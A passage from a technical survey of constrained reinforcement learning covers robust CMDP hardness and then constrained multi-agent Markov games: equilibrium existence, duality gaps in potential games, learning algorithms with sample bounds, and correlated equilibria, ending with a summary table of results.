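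A memoryless agent must treat a variable the same way whichever clause led to it. Its policy therefore amounts to one assignment for the whole formula, and the policy is feasible only if that assignment satisfies every clause. If no assignment does, every memoryless policy exceeds some limit by at least γ²/(2(2 − γ)), or about 0.37 at γ = 0.9. Allowing violations smaller than this would not make the problem easier.

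An agent that remembers the clause can always set the variable correctly, so this construction does not show that the problem is hard for policies with memory. It also leaves open the case of a single constraint.

### Which positive results remain?

The hardness result does not contradict the guarantees for RRPO, RCVI, or the method of Zhang and colleagues. Two models in the hardness construction can send the agent to different clauses with certainty, so the diameter C has its maximum value of 1 and RRPO guarantees almost nothing. The method of Zhang and colleagues uses mixtures and covers only R-contamination sets, which are a special kind of set. RCVI uses memory and takes exponential time when there are many constraints, but its guarantee has the separate problem described above.

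Kitamura and colleagues also identify two conditions, either of which lets gradient descent reach the optimum if every state has a positive starting probability. The first is that each policy has only one worst transition model. This always holds when the transition model is known, so the epigraph approach remains sound for ordinary CMDPs. The second is that one of each policy's worst models gives the highest cost for every state and action at once, which holds for (s, a)-rectangular problems without constraints. In both cases, about 1/ε⁴ updates are enough, ignoring problem-dependent factors. It is still unknown whether gradient descent always works for s-rectangular sets, in which the adversary chooses separately for each state but jointly for all actions there.

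Checking a policy is much easier than finding one. If the set of transition models is (s, a)-rectangular, a designer can use dynamic programming to efficiently compute the worst-case reward and each worst-case cost of a given memoryless policy. So even when a method has no guarantee, the designer can check whether the policy it returns is safe for every model in the set, though this doesn't show whether the policy is close to optimal.

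## What can be guaranteed for several agents who share constraints?

Several agents can often reach an equilibrium that respects shared constraints, but strong duality generally fails when they choose their actions independently. Most algorithms with proven convergence rates for finding such an equilibrium apply only to potential games, in which a single function tracks every agent's incentives.

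### Constrained Markov games

In a constrained Markov game, n agents observe the same state and act at the same time. Their joint action determines the next state, the costs and a separate reward for each agent. Each agent has its own policy and, unless stated otherwise, randomises independently of the others.

A constrained Nash equilibrium is a joint policy that satisfies all constraints and in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy while still satisfying its constraints. In an ε-equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε from such a change.

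Suppose two radios share a power budget. One transmits a share x of the time and earns x, and the other transmits a share y and earns 2y. If each has its own limit of 0.5, neither radio's choice affects how much the other may transmit. If the limit is instead x + y ≤ 1, the constraint is coupled, so when the first radio transmits 70% of the time, the second may transmit at most 30%.

Every pair with x + y = 1 is then an equilibrium, because neither radio can transmit more without breaking the limit. The total reward ranges from 1 at x = 1 to 2 at y = 1, so an equilibrium can be far from the best joint policy.

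### When does an equilibrium exist?

If the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces an ordinary CMDP. An equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy solves its own CMDP. Altman and Shwartz proved in 2000 that a finite game has an equilibrium if each agent, whatever the others do, has a policy that satisfies its constraints with some slack. This is a strong Slater condition, which *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour, 2025) describes as often unrealistic. For long-run average costs, *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria* (2012) also requires every stationary joint policy to lead to a single set of recurring states.

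The radios fail the strong Slater condition at a limit of 1, because x = 1 leaves the second radio no slack. At a limit of 1.2, each radio always has at least 0.2 slack. For cars that must avoid collisions, the condition requires that each car can prevent them however the others drive.

Without the condition, an equilibrium may not exist when agents have different constraints. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose a contribution between 0 and 1 and prefer to contribute less. Each agent's constraint requires the other to contribute at least 0.5. Both must therefore contribute at least 0.5, but either can cut its contribution to 0 without breaking its own constraint, so no equilibrium exists.

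Such a cut is not allowed if all agents share the same constraints. For this case, Jordan and Kamgarpour prove existence without the strong Slater condition. They assume that each agent's reward is concave, and each cost convex, in that agent's own strategy. They also assume a constraint qualification, which requires that wherever a constraint binds, each agent can change its strategy in a direction that lowers all the binding costs at once.

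The feasible set need not be convex and may consist of separate pieces, so fixed-point theorems for convex sets do not apply. The proof shows that each connected piece can be shrunk continuously to a point, one agent's strategy at a time, and then applies a more general fixed-point theorem. The qualification prevents sudden jumps in what an agent may do. Such a jump occurs under the constraint (x − ½)(y − ½) ≥ 0, where the second agent may choose any y when x = ½, but only y ≤ ½ when x is slightly smaller.

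This theorem covers static games, including one-step games with randomised actions, but not Markov games in general, because expected total reward is usually not concave in an agent's policy. For Markov games with infinitely many states, the known existence results still assume a Slater condition and apply only to certain classes of game. *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (2021) requires each player's action to contribute separately to rewards and transitions, and *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023) covers games that eventually stop.

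### What becomes of duality?

A Markov potential game has a function Φ of the joint policy such that, when one agent alone changes its policy, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's reward. For the radios, Φ = x + 2y. Fully cooperative games, in which all agents have the same reward, are a special case. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) proves that a joint policy that maximises Φ subject to shared constraints is a constrained Nash equilibrium.

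Subtracting a penalty λc from every agent's reward gives an unconstrained potential game, which existing algorithms can solve. But Alatur and colleagues show that the duality gap can be positive. Their example has one state, one step, two cooperating agents and a limit of 1/2 on the expected cost.

| Joint action | Shared reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose 1 | 3 | 0 |
| One chooses 1, the other 2 | 2 | 0 |
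| Both choose 2 | 4 | 1 |

If the agents choose action 2 with probabilities x and y, the expected reward is 3 − x − y + 3xy and the constraint is xy ≤ 1/2. The best choice is x = y = √½ ≈ 0.71, which gives a reward of about 3.09. The dual value is 3.5, at λ = 1. With this λ, "both choose 1" and "both choose 2" both maximise the Lagrangian, but the first gives a reward of only 3 and the second exceeds the limit by 1/2.

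A shared coin toss closes the gap. If both agents choose 1 on heads and 2 on tails, they earn 3.5 at an expected cost of exactly 1/2. Strong duality holds for one agent because a single controller can randomise over joint actions in this way. The occupancy measures of independent agents do not form a convex set because those agents cannot randomise jointly.

Feng, Dorothy and Fu stated in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (2025) that strong duality holds under the strong Slater condition. The example above is a counterexample. It satisfies the condition because either agent can bring the cost to 0 by always choosing 1. Their proof treats the set of visit distributions as convex, which is true only if agents can coordinate their random choices.

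The error affects their primal-dual algorithm, which repeatedly finds an equilibrium of the penalised game and adjusts λ, then returns one of the resulting policies at random. In the example, "both choose 2" remains an equilibrium of the penalised game until λ reaches 2. If the solver returns this equilibrium whenever it exists, λ settles near 2 and the algorithm switches between the two joint actions. About half of its policies then exceed the limit by 1/2, so the stated bound of Õ(1/ε⁵) samples does not hold in general.

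### Taking turns

Alatur and colleagues avoid the gap by letting one agent change at a time. Their algorithm, CA-CMPG, starts from a feasible joint policy and repeats these steps:

1. Each agent solves its own CMDP to within ε/2 while the others' policies stay fixed.
2. If no agent can gain more than ε/2, the algorithm stops at an ε-equilibrium.
3. Otherwise the agent with the largest gain adopts its new policy.

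Strong duality holds for each of these single-agent problems, so ordinary CMDP methods can solve them. Every change raises Φ by more than ε/2, and Φ can rise by at most nH in total, so the algorithm needs at most 2nH/ε rounds. For two agents with H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 400 rounds.

The solver must return solutions that are strictly feasible in the earlier sense, with no excess over the limit. If solutions could exceed the limit by ε, the agents might get stuck at an infeasible joint policy. Finding a feasible joint policy to start from can also be hard, but with a single constraint the agents can minimise the expected cost as if they were one controller. This problem is an ordinary MDP with a deterministic solution, which the agents can carry out independently.

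The equilibrium need not maximise Φ. In the example, if both agents start by choosing 1, they stay there and earn 3, because neither gains by switching alone.

When the transitions are unknown, the sample count depends on a worst-case slack ζ_w. This is the largest margin that an agent can secure by itself, for the least favourable agent and the least favourable policies of the others. With one constraint and a generative model, the leading term is

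Õ( n S H⁸ (A₁ + … + A_n) / (ε³ζ_w²) ),

where A_i is the number of agent i's actions. The sum matters for large groups: ten agents with five actions each have 50 actions in total but nearly ten million joint actions. The horizon dependence is severe, however. With two agents, 10 states, five actions each, H = 10 and ε = ζ_w = 1, the formula gives 20 billion samples.

Without a simulator, the agents can solve each CMDP with DOPE, the zero-violation algorithm from an earlier section. The leading term becomes Õ(nS²H¹⁰(A₁ + … + A_n)/(ε⁵d²)). Each agent must have a policy that satisfies the constraints with margin d, whatever feasible policies the others use. This is a much stronger requirement than the existence of one safe joint policy.

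In a grid world, two agents had to reach the same target while keeping their expected number of collisions below 0.1. The agents collided once with probability 0.1 under the policies that CA-CMPG found, and every time under one solution of the dual problem.

### Learning without taking turns

Agents in a market may be unable or unwilling to take turns. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, let all agents update at the same time. Each agent sees only the state, its own actions and rewards, and a cost that is the same for everyone.

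From the current joint policy π_t, the algorithm approximately solves

maximise Φ(π) − ‖π − π_t‖²/(2η)

subject to V_c(π) + ‖π − π_t‖²/(2η) + β ≤ b,

where β is a small safety margin. With a small enough η, the quadratic terms make this proximal problem concave, although the original problem is not. The agents solve it with switching gradients. While the estimated cost is acceptable, each agent moves its policy to raise its own reward; otherwise each moves to lower the cost. No agent needs to know Φ, because its own reward has the same gradient with respect to its own policy.

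The theorem requires a strictly feasible starting policy and a starting distribution that covers every state the agents may visit. It also requires a uniform Slater condition: for every strictly feasible π_t, some policy must satisfy the quadratic constraint, without β, by at least a fixed margin. Under these conditions, the agents reach an ε-equilibrium within O(1/ε⁴) iterations if gradients are exact, or Õ(1/ε⁷) samples if the agents must estimate the gradients. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the sample bound is 10 million, compared with 100,000 for safe exploration in turns.

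The guarantee is only that some policy in the run is an ε-equilibrium, and it may not be the last one. Policies inside the switching loop may break the limit. The agents still have to coordinate by running the same algorithm and picking the same random stopping point in each loop.

Jordan and Kamgarpour's log-barrier method keeps every iterate feasible, but only for static potential games. With one shared constraint, each agent follows the gradient of

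own reward + η log(b − expected cost).

The logarithm goes to negative infinity as the cost approaches b, which pushes the agents back. The step size shrinks with the remaining margin so that simultaneous moves cannot raise the cost above b. In the two-agent example with η = 0.1, agents that start at x = y = 0.5 move to about 0.66, where the expected cost is 0.43. Agents that start at 0.2 move to 0.

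If the algorithm starts from a strictly feasible point, at least one of its first O(1/ε³) iterates is an ε-equilibrium. Without coupled constraints, the bound is O(1/ε²). The guarantee requires exact gradients and a stronger constraint qualification than the existence theorem does. Everywhere near the constraint limit, some joint change of strategies must increase the margin at no less than a fixed rate.

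### Correlated equilibria

Outside potential games, even unconstrained Nash equilibria are hard to compute. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute. In a correlated equilibrium, a referee draws a joint action and tells each agent only its own part, and no agent gains by departing from that advice. The constrained version considers only departures that keep the agent's constraints satisfied. The shared coin toss in the two-agent example is such an equilibrium, since an agent that ignores the coin lowers the reward to 2.

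Constraints complicate the definition of equilibrium because an agent that considers departing faces a CMDP, and its best departure may have to randomise. Ni and colleagues prove that it is enough to check randomised departures that depend only on the current state and advice, without memory of earlier steps. Checking only deterministic departures gives a weaker notion of equilibrium.

They also state that a constrained correlated equilibrium exists in Markov games with shared constraints under a much weaker condition than strong Slater. Their July 2025 proof takes the union of the agents' improvement maps. A fixed point of that union ensures only that one agent cannot gain, so the proof as printed does not establish the theorem.

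*Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hakami and Dehghan, 2014) presents a method for general-sum games, where the agents' rewards can be related in any way. The method updates three quantities at different speeds. The joint policy changes fastest, based on each agent's regret for actions it did not take, followed by the estimated action values and then the multipliers. The method converges to the set of correlated equilibria, but the theorem gives no rate. Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022) introduced a primal-dual algorithm for the same kind of equilibrium.

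Efficient computation of constrained correlated equilibria is not guaranteed. Ni and colleagues cite a 2025 result that computing them is intractable when agents have different coupled constraints. Whether it is also intractable when agents share constraints is an open question.

### Zero-sum games, budgets and convex utilities

*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe MARL* proves bounds of order √T on regret and constraint violation in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Jordan and Kamgarpour note that static zero-sum games become intractable when the players have different coupled constraints, even if the rewards are convex for one player and concave for the other.

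Constraints that must hold on every run have a separate theory. *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* efficiently computes approximately feasible equilibria by rounding costs, much as the single-agent methods do.

In a convex Markov game, each agent maximises a concave function of its occupancy measure, as the single agent does in a convex CMDP. In *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026) also allow utilities that depend on several agents' visits, such as how well a team covers an area. They prove that Nash equilibria exist and that, if every state has a positive starting probability, these equilibria are exactly the joint policies at which no agent's gradient gives a direction of improvement. For potential games, policy gradient needs Õ(1/ε⁴) samples with a generative model and Õ(1/ε⁵) without one. These results do not cover constraints on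 cost.

The table omits constants, logarithms and problem size.

| Result | Games covered | Constraints | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Shwartz | general-sum Markov games | may differ between agents | Nash equilibrium exists under strong Slater |
| Jordan and Kamgarpour, existence | general-sum static games | shared | Nash equilibrium exists |
| Alatur and colleagues | Markov potential games | shared; sample bounds for one | ε-equilibrium: 1/ε³ samples with a simulator, 1/ε⁵ with safe exploration |
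| Jordan and colleagues | Markov potential games | one shared cost | ε-equilibrium: 1/ε⁴ iterations or 1/ε⁷ samples |
| Jordan and Kamgarpour, log barrier | static potential games | shared | ε-equilibrium: 1/ε³ iterations, all feasible |
| Hakami and Dehghan | general-sum Markov games | may differ between agents | convergence to correlated equilibria, no rate |
| *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe MARL* | two-player zero-sum Markov games | expected cost | regret and violation √T |
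| Barakat and colleagues | potential games with concave utilities | none | ε-equilibrium: 1/ε⁴ samples with a simulator, 1/ε⁵ without |
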